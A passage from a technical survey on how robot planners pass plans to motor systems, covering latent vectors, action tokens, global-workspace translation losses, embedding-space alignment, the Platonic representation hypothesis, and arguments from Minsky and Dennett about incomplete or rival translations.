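A robot can also benefit from learning to predict images without generating any while it works. *DSWAM* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a policy to predict both future video and actions, but used only the actions on the robot. On folding tasks, with the same robot, training data and scoring, this policy succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for an earlier vision-language-action model. Its average time was 1 minute 44 seconds, down from 2 minutes 18 seconds. This approach avoids the delay of generating images, but leaves none for a person to inspect. NVIDIA has previewed GR00T N2, another of these "world action models".

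### Latent vectors

NVIDIA describes GR00T N1.7 as a dual-system design, in which the backbone passes latent vectors to the action module. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the action module has 32 layers, some of which draw on the backbone's activity. By default, only one in four of those layers uses the vectors for the words of the instruction, and the others use the vectors for the images.

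Latent vectors can carry any distinction that proved useful in training, including ones that have no name. They also update quickly, because the backbone computes them for each new chunk. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that in the earlier GR00T N1.5, the backbone runs once and the action module then refines the chunk in four steps. Shao (2026), in *Technical Report*, measured about 70 milliseconds for the backbone and action module of N1.7 together. Replacing the repeated refinement with a single step cut this to 30.6 milliseconds, but the robot succeeded less often. Shao suggests this may be partly because a single step averages different ways of doing a task, as in the example of the hand and the bowl.

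The two parts can also run at different speeds, with a large vision-language model updating its latent vectors slowly while a small policy uses the latest ones to respond quickly to new images. If such a robot handles moving objects better, the small policy's speed may be the reason, so the improvement wouldn't show that latent vectors work better than sentences.

Latent vectors don't need labels for training. Training can use errors in the robot's actions to adjust both the backbone and the action module, so that the backbone learns to produce more useful vectors. Adjusting the backbone this way can overwrite what it learned from the web, so π0.7 blocks these adjustments. *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, keeps the backbones of several models fixed and trains only their action modules. Cai and colleagues blocked adjustments to the backbone at first, then allowed them so that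 it could adapt to robot control.

People can't read latent vectors directly, although researchers have tools for extracting some of the information in them. Robots that use sentences have the same problem. π0.7's subtask enters the backbone as text that a person can read, but the action expert, which produces the movements, receives only the backbone's activity.

### Which form works best

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because the robots, data and tasks differ. Gao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by combining different kinds of plan with the same low-level policy design. Their tests included Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position; LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages; and a box-packing task with a real robot and new combinations of objects.

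| Plan | Push-T | LIBERO-Long | Box packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 58.0% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Sentences | 62.0% | 75.6% | – |
| Continuous predicted video | 70.0% | 84.0% | 5% |
| Evenly spaced pictures | 72.0% | 82.4% | 20% |
| DreamCan's selected pictures | 86.0% | 91.2% | 65% |

Pictures did better than sentences on both simulated tasks, but the choice of pictures also mattered a lot. On LIBERO-Long, evenly spaced pictures beat sentences by 6.8 percentage points, and DreamCan's selected pictures beat evenly spaced ones by another 8.8. Continuous video did poorly on the real robot, perhaps because prediction errors build up over a long video and the robot has to follow every frame.

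Plans written as sentences did worse than no plan only on LIBERO-Long, though Gao and colleagues state this result without that limit. Push-T also put sentences at a disadvantage, because it depends on exactly where and in which direction the robot pushes the block. A task like salting food would probably suit sentences better.

Larger models with no separate picture planner also did well. π0.5 scored 92.4% on LIBERO-Long, and LingBot-VA, which predicts both video and actions, scored 98.5%. DreamCan's low-level policy has 0.1 billion parameters, far fewer than either model, but its planner is a video model with 5 billion.

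Current evidence suggests that the best form depends on the task. Sentences are suited to giving the order of steps and facts that aren't visible, marks and points to picking out an object, and pictures to showing exact arrangements. This is a practical reason to let a planner choose between forms. When Chen and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf vision-language model that choice, it did better on multi-step tasks than the same model limited to subtask sentences.

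### Words and movements in one stream

Some designs represent movements as *action tokens* in the same stream as words, with no separate action module. The simplest method divides the range of each motor command into bins and gives each bin its own token. A language model generates the action tokens one after another, as it would generate a sentence.

Dividing a joint's 360° range into 256 bins makes each bin about 1.4° wide. If the hand is 0.63 m from the joint, an error of half a bin moves it by nearly 8 mm. A chunk of 50 commands for seven joints would take 350 tokens. Physical Intelligence's FAST method compresses a chunk into fewer tokens, and the company reports that this made training five times faster.

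Wang and colleagues list results on their kitchen tasks for four ways of producing actions from the same family of vision-language models. FAST tokens had the lowest average success, 39.0%. Two designs with flow-matching action modules scored 43.9% and 47.8%, and a design that outputs a whole chunk of continuous numbers at once scored 48.8%. That last design follows OpenVLA-OFT, which, according to *When to Switch* (2026), produces the chunk with a single language model and without gradually removing noise. A robot can therefore avoid action tokens without a large separate action module. On this benchmark, using tokens seems to have reduced success more than lacking such a module did.

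π0.7 combines the two approaches. Its backbone learns to predict FAST tokens in training, which gives it information about movement, but the robot acts only on the continuous output of the action expert.

A common token stream lets one network learn from web text and robot recordings by the same method, and lets its action tokens depend on any earlier word without a hand-built translator. But the words and movements in that stream still differ in format, because their tokens are related in different ways. An action token halfway between two others can stand for the angle halfway between theirs, but no word is halfway between "cup" and "shelf". Replacing "red" with "blue" in an instruction still leaves a sensible one, whereas replacing one angle in a chunk may make the arm jerk. A planner can also negate a sentence or draw inferences from it, but it's unclear what it would mean to negate a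 chunk of 350 joint angles.

Chen and colleagues' waypoint commands are written as text, in lists of pixel coordinates, but work as a path. Sloman made a similar observation about pictures stored as assertions.

A common stream therefore mostly hides the difference in format. The network still has to turn "pick up the red cup" into a series of angles, but it does so across its internal layers, with no intermediate message that a person could read. The difference might be smaller inside the network than in the tokens, for example if the network used similar patterns of activity for the word "left" and for a movement to the left. Researchers would have to examine that activity to find out, because the token stream would look the same either way.

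## Translating between learned codes through a shared space

A robot with separately trained networks for vision, language and movement needs a way to turn one network's latent vectors into another's. With a shared workspace, each network needs only an encoder into the workspace and a decoder out of it, rather than a separate translator for every other network. The encoders and decoders learn in training what the workspace's dimensions stand for, so engineers don't have to decide this themselves, as they would with a conceptual space.

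### From module to workspace and back

The idea comes from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, specialised processes in the brain compete to put information into a common space, which makes it available to all the others. VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, proposed building such a space from neural networks and called it a *global latent workspace*. The design can be useful whether or not the theory is right about consciousness. It works as follows:

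1. Engineers train each module on its own kind of data and then freeze it. The vision module, for example, learns to turn an image of a red cup into a latent vector.
2. An attention mechanism selects which modules can write to the workspace. It compares a query, which depends on the current task, with a key from each module. A very surprising input can get in whatever the task is.
3. An encoder converts the selected module's latent vector into a workspace vector.
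4. Decoders convert the workspace vector into the codes of all the other modules. This is the *broadcast*.
5. The translated vectors wait in copies inside the workspace, and affect only the modules that are connected to it at the time. The motor module's copy may therefore contain a suitable grasp while the arm stays still.

The broadcast makes information available but does not guarantee that any module uses it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a causal protocol for checking this kind of computation in a language model.

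VanRullen and Kanai expect the workspace to be about as large as one module's latent space, or somewhat larger, but much smaller than all the modules' latent spaces combined, so it can't hold everything at once.

Goyal and Bengio (2020) argue in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that networks would cope better with new situations if they stored knowledge in small, fairly independent pieces and recombined them as needed. This is a broader reason to want a common language between modules, because pieces can be recombined freely only if each can use what the others produce, which is easiest if they share a code. But nothing in the design of a shared vector space gives its vectors separable parts or a way to express "not", so it is not a language in Fodor's sense.

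### Four training losses

Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a version for images and text. Let *x* be the vision module's latent vector for an image and *y* the language module's latent vector for a caption. The encoders e_v and e_t map *x* and *y* into the workspace, and the decoders d_v (vision) and d_t (text) map out of it. Training adjusts these four networks to reduce four *losses*, which measure different kinds of error. Below, ‖a − b‖² is the squared distance between vectors a and b, and "mean" is the average over the training examples.

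The *translation loss* compares a translated vector with the correct one. It needs matched pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), in which caption *i* describes image *i*:

L_translation = ½ [mean ‖d_t(e_v(xᵢ)) − yᵢ‖² + mean ‖d_v(e_t(yᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²]

The *half-cycle loss* sends a vector into the workspace and straight back to its own module:

L_half = ½ [mean ‖d_v(e_v(x)) − x‖² + mean ‖d_t(e_t(y)) − y‖²]

The *full-cycle loss* translates a vector into the other module's code and then back again:

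L_full = ½ [mean ‖d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) − x‖² + mean ‖d_t(e_v(d_v(e_t(y)))) − y‖²]

The *contrastive loss* makes an image and its own caption land close together in the workspace, and keeps other captions away. It uses the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between image *i* and caption *j*, which is 1 if their workspace vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

sᵢⱼ = e_v(xᵢ) · e_t(yⱼ) / (‖e_v(xᵢ)‖ ‖e_t(yⱼ)‖)

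L_contrastive = −Σᵢ Σⱼ [mᵢⱼ ln sᵢⱼ + (1 − mᵢⱼ) ln(1 − sᵢⱼ)]

Here mᵢⱼ is 1 for a matched pair and 0 otherwise. A matched pair with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds 0.69. This formula works only for similarities between 0 and 1. Later versions of the workspace use a related loss that accepts negative similarities and is lower when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others.

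The total loss is a weighted sum of the four losses. The contrastive loss trains only the encoders. Devillers and colleagues therefore don't count a model such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions in this way, as a global workspace, because it has a common space but no decoders to broadcast from it. The translation loss alone isn't enough either, because image-to-text and text-to-image translation could use two unrelated spaces.

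Adding the half-cycle loss can join the two spaces. If translation is perfect, d_t(e_v(x)) = y, and if the half-cycle is perfect, d_t(e_t(y)) = y. The text decoder then gives the same output for e_v(x) and e_t(y), so these two vectors must be equal if the decoder never maps different workspace vectors to the same output.

Both cycle losses can use images without captions and captions without images, which are much easier to collect than matched pairs. Devillers and colleagues tested how much this helps on Simple Shapes, a set of small images that each show one coloured shape on a black background. When they used numerical descriptions instead of English captions, a model that also trained on unpaired data needed 5,000 matched pairs to do about as well as one trained on 30,000 matched pairs alone. Across their tests, using unpaired data reduced the number of matched pairs needed by a factor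 of four to seven.

### How red becomes "blue"

The cycle losses can't replace matched pairs entirely. Suppose the vision module represents a red image as 1 and a blue image as −1, and the language module represents the word "red" as 1 and "blue" as −1. Training has produced these encoders and decoders, where *z* is the workspace vector:

e_v(x) = x  d_v(z) = z  e_t(y) = −y  d_t(z) = −z

| Path | Steps | Squared error |
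|---|---|---|
| Half-cycle from an image | red image (1) → workspace (1) → red image (1) | 0 |
| Half-cycle from a word | "red" (1) → workspace (−1) → "red" (1) | 0 |
| Full cycle from an image | red image (1) → workspace (1) → "blue" (−1) → workspace (1) → red image (1) | 0 |
| Full cycle from a word | "red" (1) → workspace (−1) → blue image (−1) → workspace (−1) → "red" (1) | 0 |
| Translation of an image | red image (1) → workspace (1) → "blue" (−1), when the caption is "red" (1) | 4 |

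The results for blue are the same with the signs reversed. Every translation is wrong, yet both cycle losses are zero because the second mistake in each full cycle undoes the first. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about rival translations between human languages.

The swap can be detected from a single matched pair. For a red image with the caption "red", the translation loss is 4 instead of 0. The cosine similarity between image and caption is −1 instead of 1, so a contrastive loss that accepts negative values would also detect the error.

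One known pair is enough here because two colours and two words can be matched one-to-one in only two ways. Devillers and colleagues give the example of matching the letters a, b and c with the numbers 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to do this, so two known pairs are needed to settle the third. Two sets of ten items can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and if nothing else narrows them down, it takes nine known pairs to find the right one.

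In practice the codes usually have some structure that reduces this number. For example, hues can be arranged in a circle. A translator that preserves the distances around the circle can go wrong only by rotating or flipping the circle. One matched pair leaves two possible translations, and a second pair shows which is correct unless its hue is the same as the first or directly opposite.

The pairs also have to cover every property that could be swapped. Pairs that differ only in colour would not reveal that the workspace had swapped left and right. For a robot reaching for a cup, that would be a worse mistake than swapping colours.

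### Combining inputs that disagree

The first version of the workspace took input from one module at a time. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, let several modules write to it at once. If gᵢ is the encoded vector from module *i*, the fused workspace vector is

z = tanh(α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …)

The weights αᵢ are zero or positive and add up to 1, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1.

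To choose the weights, the system first fuses the inputs equally and turns the result into a query. It then turns each gᵢ into a key and multiplies the key by the query to get a score. A softmax function converts the scores into weights. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested whether this selector alone could protect the system from bad inputs. They trained the workspace and classifiers on clean data, froze both, and then trained only the selector on data in which all but one of the inputs were corrupted. On Simple Shapes, the selector had 4,544 parameters, while the comparison systems, GMU and DynMM, retrained 113,340 and 92,578 on the corrupted data. The selector did better than both at most noise levels not used in training. The parameter counts somewhat exaggerate its advantage because they leave out the workspace, which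 had already been trained on clean data.

The selector also transferred to new situations. In one test, one of the three kinds of input was always noisy during training but was sometimes the only clean one afterwards. The selector's accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the accuracy of GMU and DynMM fell much further.

The test on clean data was to identify film genres from posters and plot summaries. The workspace scored 65.3 out of 100 with the selector and 60.4 with random weights, while the best earlier system listed scored 63.3. But the workspace had the genre labels as a third input during training, and some of the other systems did not. With a different pair of pretrained modules, the workspace scored only 53.5.

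Fusion can also produce a state that matches none of the inputs. Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (*Multimodal Dreaming*, 2025) gave a workspace a description of a small red shape and an image of a shape that differed in colour and size. When they weighted the two inputs equally, the decoded image showed a colour and size halfway between them. An observer might think the system had seen such a shape. ACT-R's blended memories can lead to the same mistake.

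### Chained operations and imagined moves

A workspace can also pass a result through several modules in turn. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tests this on addition where only the last digit of the sum is kept. To add 3 to 2, the system reads the 2 into the workspace, applies an add-one module three times, and sends the 5 to an output module. A small recurrent network called the router learns which module to use at each step.

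The simplest version represented each digit as a list of nine 0s and a single 1, and its designers wrote the add-one module by hand. It solved every problem. A second version read images of handwritten digits and learned the add-one operation, although the researchers supplied the correct sequence of modules during training. Its test accuracy was 90.0%.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also excluded some step counts from training and compared the system with two standard sequence models, an LSTM and a Transformer. The workspace did significantly better in all but one condition. However, the comparison used the version with the hand-written module, so the workspace only had to learn when to add one, while the other models had to learn addition from examples.

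Maytié and colleagues used a workspace for planning. Their agent had to move a shape to the centre of an image and turn it to point upwards, in steps of one pixel or about 5.6°. It received the image and a list of the shape's attributes. A network called a *world model* learned to predict the next workspace vector and the reward after each action. The agent then practised on these predictions instead of in the real environment.

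The resulting system, GW-Dreamer, reached a good level of performance after about 20,000 steps in the environment. Dreamer, an established method that also practises on predictions, took about 200,000. A version of Dreamer with the same pretrained modules as GW-Dreamer but no workspace also took about 200,000, which suggests that the workspace reduced the number of steps needed. But the 20,000 steps don't include the workspace's earlier training on randomly sampled images and attributes. GW-Dreamer's final performance was also slightly lower than Dreamer's.

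When the researchers removed either the images or the attributes, GW-Dreamer still solved the task, but the systems without a workspace failed. The test was easier for GW-Dreamer in one respect, because the researchers set its fusion weights to ignore the missing input.

These experiments all use small or simple tasks. In Simple Shapes, the attributes and the image describe nearly the same facts, which makes translation unusually easy. In GW-Dreamer, a separate network chooses movements from the world model's internal state, and the movements don't pass through the workspace as a code of their own. The experiments therefore show that a workspace can link images with descriptions, but they don't yet show that it can link a planner's sentences with motor commands.

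### Aligning separately trained spaces

The workspace's encoders and decoders learn together, but engineers may want to connect two trained networks that learned their codes independently. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes methods for doing this with *anchors*, which are inputs that both networks have processed.

With *relative representations*, a network describes each item by its cosine similarity to the anchors instead of by its own coordinates. Suppose network B has learned the same arrangement as network A but rotated by 90°:

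| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, a red cup | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2, a blue plate | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New item, a red plate | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| The red plate's similarities to anchors 1 and 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The red plate has different coordinates in A and B, but its similarities to the anchors are the same. They would also stay the same if all of B's vectors were twice as long. A decoder trained on similarities from A could therefore work with similarities from B. The two networks' vectors don't need the same number of coordinates, because with 300 anchors, vectors of 512 and 2,048 numbers both become lists of 300 similarities.

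Other differences between networks do change the similarities. If A's first coordinates were doubled but its second coordinates stayed the same, the red plate would be at (1.2, 0.8). Its similarities to the red cup and the blue plate would be 0.83 and 0.55, so it would now be closer to the red cup. The method also depends on matching the anchors correctly. If someone exchanged B's two anchors, the similarities would be (0.8, 0.6), much as in the red-blue swap.

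*Latent space translation* uses the anchors to calculate a map directly from one space to the other. In the example, the two anchors are enough to find the linear map, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a) and so takes the red plate from (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). B's existing decoder can then use the result without being retrained to take similarities as input.

### Translation without matched pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and translated between text models without any matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, takes a vector *u* from the first model through an input adapter A₁, a shared network T and an output adapter B₂:

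F(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u)))

It uses versions of the half-cycle and full-cycle losses, which could both be zero even if every translation were wrong. Two further losses make this less likely. For the *adversarial loss*, another network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that this network misclassifies. The *vector space preservation loss* penalises changes in how similar the vectors are to one another.

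In the colour example, if 70% of images are red and 70% of captions say "red", a swapped translator produces "blue" 70% of the time, and the adversarial loss can detect the mismatch with the captions. It can't detect the swap if red and blue are equally common. But if there are also orange images, whose vectors lie close to those of red images, the swap puts "orange" close to "blue", which the preservation loss penalises. A swap of red and orange would be harder to detect, since both are at similar distances from blue.

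For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on vectors from two separate sets of a million short texts. They tested whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 combinations of source and target model, the correct vector was closest 82% to 100% of the time. In six of these, both models were built on the same kind of network, BERT, and comparing their vectors without translation already found the right match at least 99% of the time. The results for the other 14 are more significant, because the untranslated vectors gave matches no better than chance.

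Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors, which can be misleading. For translation from the model GTR to the model E5, vec2vec had an average similarity of 0.83 and found the right match 84% of the time. A simpler method that matched vectors directly had the same average similarity but almost never found the right match. E5's vectors are probably so close together that even a wrong one is similar to the correct one.

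Performance fell on texts unlike the training data. On medical records, translation from GTR to E5 found the right record only 1% of the time, although average similarity was still 0.82. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

### Do large models converge?

vec2vec's success depends on the models having similarly arranged spaces. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general reason to expect this, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a common representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

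Their main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. More capable language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models, but the overlap was still small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

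Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs instead of 1,024, and the overlap fell to 0.008. With so many to choose from, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same model of car. Two vision models, or two language models, continued to agree when the collection grew, so a larger collection does not always reduce overlap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the trend towards more overlap levels off for recent language models.

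In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures that compare all the distances in two spaces, not just those between nearest neighbours, can give larger networks higher similarity scores even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match, which is more likely to score highly by chance when there are more pairs.

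To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times to see what scores arise by chance, and counted only the excess. Suppose the score is 0.40 and chance rarely gives more than 0.30. The corrected score is then (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

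Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this conclusion goes too far. Correcting the score of the best-matching layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers, the original trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the spaces converge as a whole.

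They also attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the test becoming stricter as the collection grows. The ten nearest of 1,024 items are roughly the nearest 1%, but the ten nearest of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007%. Both groups find that the overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. The two groups therefore agree on much of the data, which support shared broad structure better than shared detail.

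*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement on how items are related from agreement on exact distances. Shi and colleagues report that it finds models also agree on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But they calculate that about 88% of the links that image and text models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this is mostly the same evidence as agreement on nearest neighbours.

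The disagreement is partly about what counts as convergence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the claim can't be assessed without specifying which differences between two spaces to ignore. If any linear map is allowed, convergence can be trivial. For example, if a network represents 1,024 images as vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually match them to any 1,024 captions, including the wrong ones. If only distance-preserving maps are allowed, models of different sizes will generally fail the test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what the models are supposed to be converging to.

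### How convergence would affect translation

If the distances between corresponding points were the same in two spaces, translating between them would take only a rotation or reflection and perhaps a shift, which engineers could calculate from a modest number of matched pairs. If the spaces were irregular enough, engineers might need no pairs, as in vec2vec. If the spaces share only broad neighbourhoods, the same methods would turn an image of a red cup into a vector among captions about cups, but might not find the right caption.

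Even if the codes converged completely, translation could not add information that the input lacks. If a caption omits which way a cup's handle points, it can't be translated into a vector that reliably specifies the direction. Symmetries would also remain a problem, because a translator that swaps left and right can preserve every distance.

Translation doesn't require convergence, because with enough matched pairs, a workspace's encoders and decoders can learn to connect spaces that are arranged very differently. This matters for robots, since most of the evidence for convergence comes from images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

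There is also reason to doubt that motor codes would converge with the others. Suppose a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 0.4 m long, and it reaches for the cup 0.63 m from its shoulder. It can put its hand there with its elbow bent about 75° in either direction, so two postures that coincide on a map of hand positions have elbow angles about 150° apart. A translator that relied on neighbours in one code also being neighbours in the other would have trouble with this, but the robot could collect matched pairs by moving its arm and recording the joint angles along with the camera image.

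## Why a translation can be incomplete or have rivals

A translator with plenty of training examples can still leave something out, choose arbitrarily between several correct answers, or settle on a reading that fits the evidence no better than another. The red-blue swap was a mistake of the last kind, and a single matched pair exposed it. Minsky thought that the parts of a mind often have too little in common for any translation between them to exist.

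### Minsky's argument

In *In-Sight*, a short section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky supposes that a human brain contains hundreds of kinds of "computers" that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. They almost certainly represent things in different ways, and their signals are surely less alike than two human languages are. If one part asked an unrelated part a question, the second could not tell what the question was, and the first could not understand the answer. Minsky concludes that most pairs of parts can't communicate at all.

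The parts nevertheless work together. Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, explains this by *exploitation*, in which one part triggers another for its effects without any information about how the other produces them. For example, a robot's planner exploits the arm controller when it sends Grasp(c) and waits for the cup to leave the table. A part that manages several others would be overwhelmed by their internal details, so it works from summaries that they prepare. A mind built this way needs few connections and little translation, so its working is not evidence that anyone could translate between its parts.

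*Internal Communication*, the next section of the book, claims that the smaller two internal languages are, the harder it is to translate between them. A word in a human language has many meanings, and a translator's main task is to narrow them down to one that the other language shares. Two small parts may have no meaning in common. Minsky's example is Add, a part that helps to stack blocks by turning on two others, Get and Put. Get and Put respond because of how they are wired, and Minsky thinks it is pointless to ask what the signal means to them.

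### Testing the claim on a thermostat

A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since its "language" is tiny and anyone can describe its state. McCarthy suggested that a thermostat could have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that such descriptions are sometimes correct if people make them conservatively.

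Describing a state is easier than saying what it stands for. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* points out that a purely physical account covers everything a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs or goals. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adds that the same mechanism, with different attachments, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside the mechanism makes its state about heat. On its own, the state means something closer to "the A is too F", and the attachments determine what A and F are.

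The thermostat is also easy to describe because English has a large vocabulary, including words for rooms, tanks, switches and temperatures, and the person describing the device can see what it is attached to. Small codes can be harder to translate into each other. Suppose a robot has a fan switch that is on or off and a fingertip sensor that registers contact or no contact. An engineer can explain both in English, but neither code can be translated into the other. Their states can be matched one to one in two ways, and both are wrong because neither code has a state about what the other represents.

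So Minsky's claim holds for two small codes with nothing in common, and for anyone who can observe only the signals, but not for an observer who has a rich language and can also see the wiring and the surroundings.

A mathematical result supports the part about signals. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies translation with few or no matched examples. For two simplified models of language, it proves limits on the error that fall as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more in common. Experiments on artificial data agreed. The results suggest that people may be able to translate animal communication if it is complex enough. The reason is probably much the same as for vec2vec, which had a million texts' worth of structure to match, whereas a two-state switch offers almost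 none.

### Detail that doesn't fit in the message

Even when two codes overlap, one may carry far more information than the other. A robot arm with seven joints that receives 50 commands a second, each with 10 bits of precision, receives at most

7 × 50 × 10 = 3,500 bits per second

Ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, so a joint with a range of 360° could move in steps of about 0.35°.

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much information speech carries per second, using recordings of 170 people reading the same 15 short texts in 17 languages. The estimate multiplies the number of syllables per second by the average information per syllable, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster, and the average rate across languages was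 about 39 bits per second. At that rate, fully describing one second of the arm's commands could take a minute and a half.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because 3,500 bits per second is only an upper bound. The commands would reach it only if all 1,024 values were equally likely every time, regardless of what the joint had just done and what the other joints were doing. Real arms move smoothly, so earlier motion helps predict each command. If it narrowed each command down to four equally likely values, each would carry 2 bits and the total would fall to 700 bits per second. In a simple reach, the whole path might follow from the starting and final postures. Someone who knew the starting posture would then need only the seven final joint angles, or 70 bits, which would take less than two seconds to say in a code as efficient as ordinary speech.

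The speech figure of 39 bits per second already accounts for some predictability, because Coupé and colleagues measured how uncertain a syllable is when the previous syllable in the same word is known. Longer contexts would make syllables more predictable, so this figure may also be somewhat too high. The real ratio between movement and speech depends on the movement. It is probably small for reaching across an empty table and much larger for working a key into a stiff lock, where each correction depends on what the fingers have just felt.

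Engineers can avoid this kind of loss by recording every command and studying the record later. The planner can't, because it has to choose the next step while the arm is moving, and neither can a person listening to a spoken report. Whether the loss matters depends on what the summary is for. "The arm is reaching for the cup" is enough for a planner that only has to wait, but a person who wants to know whether the elbow will hit a glass needs details that the sentence omits. The surgeon's "Do that!" also omits such details.

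### One position, two postures

A message can also be complete and exact but correspond to several states in the other code. Take an arm with an upper arm and a forearm of 0.5 m each, and the cup 0.6 m ahead of the shoulder and 0.2 m to the left. Let θ₁ be the angle of the upper arm from straight ahead, with left positive, and θ₂ the angle by which the elbow bends the forearm away from the line of the upper arm. For the hand to be at the cup,

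0.5 cos θ₁ + 0.5 cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = 0.6
0.5 sin θ₁ + 0.5 sin(θ₁ + θ₂) = 0.2

Squaring both equations and adding them eliminates θ₁:

0.5 + 0.5 cos θ₂ = 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4

Therefore cos θ₂ = −0.2, and θ₂ is either 101.5° or −101.5°, since an angle and its negative have the same cosine. Because the two links are equally long, the line from shoulder to hand runs midway between their directions, which gives

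θ₁ + θ₂/2 = arctan(0.2 / 0.6) ≈ 18.4°

Subtracting half of each elbow angle gives a shoulder angle of about −32° or 69°.

| Posture | Shoulder | Elbow | Where the elbow is | Where the hand is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow to the right | −32° | 102° | 0.42 m ahead, 0.27 m right | 0.60 m ahead, 0.20 m left |
| Elbow to the left | 69° | −102° | 0.18 m ahead, 0.47 m left | 0.60 m ahead, 0.20 m left |
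| Average of the two | 18° | 0° | 0.47 m ahead, 0.16 m left | 0.95 m ahead, 0.32 m left |

The last row shows what a translator might produce if it were trained to minimise the average squared error on examples that contained both postures equally often. The arm would be straight, and the hand would be 0.37 m beyond the cup.

Measuring the cup's position more precisely doesn't help, because even a position accurate to the nearest micrometre would fit both postures. The missing information is a single bit, whether the elbow is to the left or the right. An arm with seven joints usually has a continuous range of possible postures, because only six numbers are needed to specify the hand's position and orientation.

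Translating the cup's position into joint angles and back gives the right position whichever posture the translator produced, so this test doesn't reveal that another posture would also fit. Translating from angles to position and back is a better check, because the translator may return the other posture.

Translating a position into a posture requires adding information that the position lacked, and translating a state into words can add information too. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply "How many?" The customer wanted no particular number, so any answer would make the wish look more definite than it was. Similarly, if a robot's state indicates only that the cup is near the edge of the table, but its reporting system always gives a distance, a reader who sees "4 cm from the edge" may think the robot had represented that distance.

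### Dennett on brain writing

There is a fact about which posture the arm is in, and anyone can check it by looking at the elbow. For some internal states, it is less clear that there is a fact to find. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1981), Dennett describes Sam, a respected art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are poor and be acting out of loyalty, or love may have blinded him into thinking they are good. He would say and do the same things either way, up to his death. A brain scientist may not be able to settle the question by looking for the belief written in Sam's brain.

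Dennett sets six conditions for such brain writing:

1. It has a grammar, so that someone who learns the code can read sentences they have never seen before.
2. Differences between sentences correspond to physical differences in the brain.
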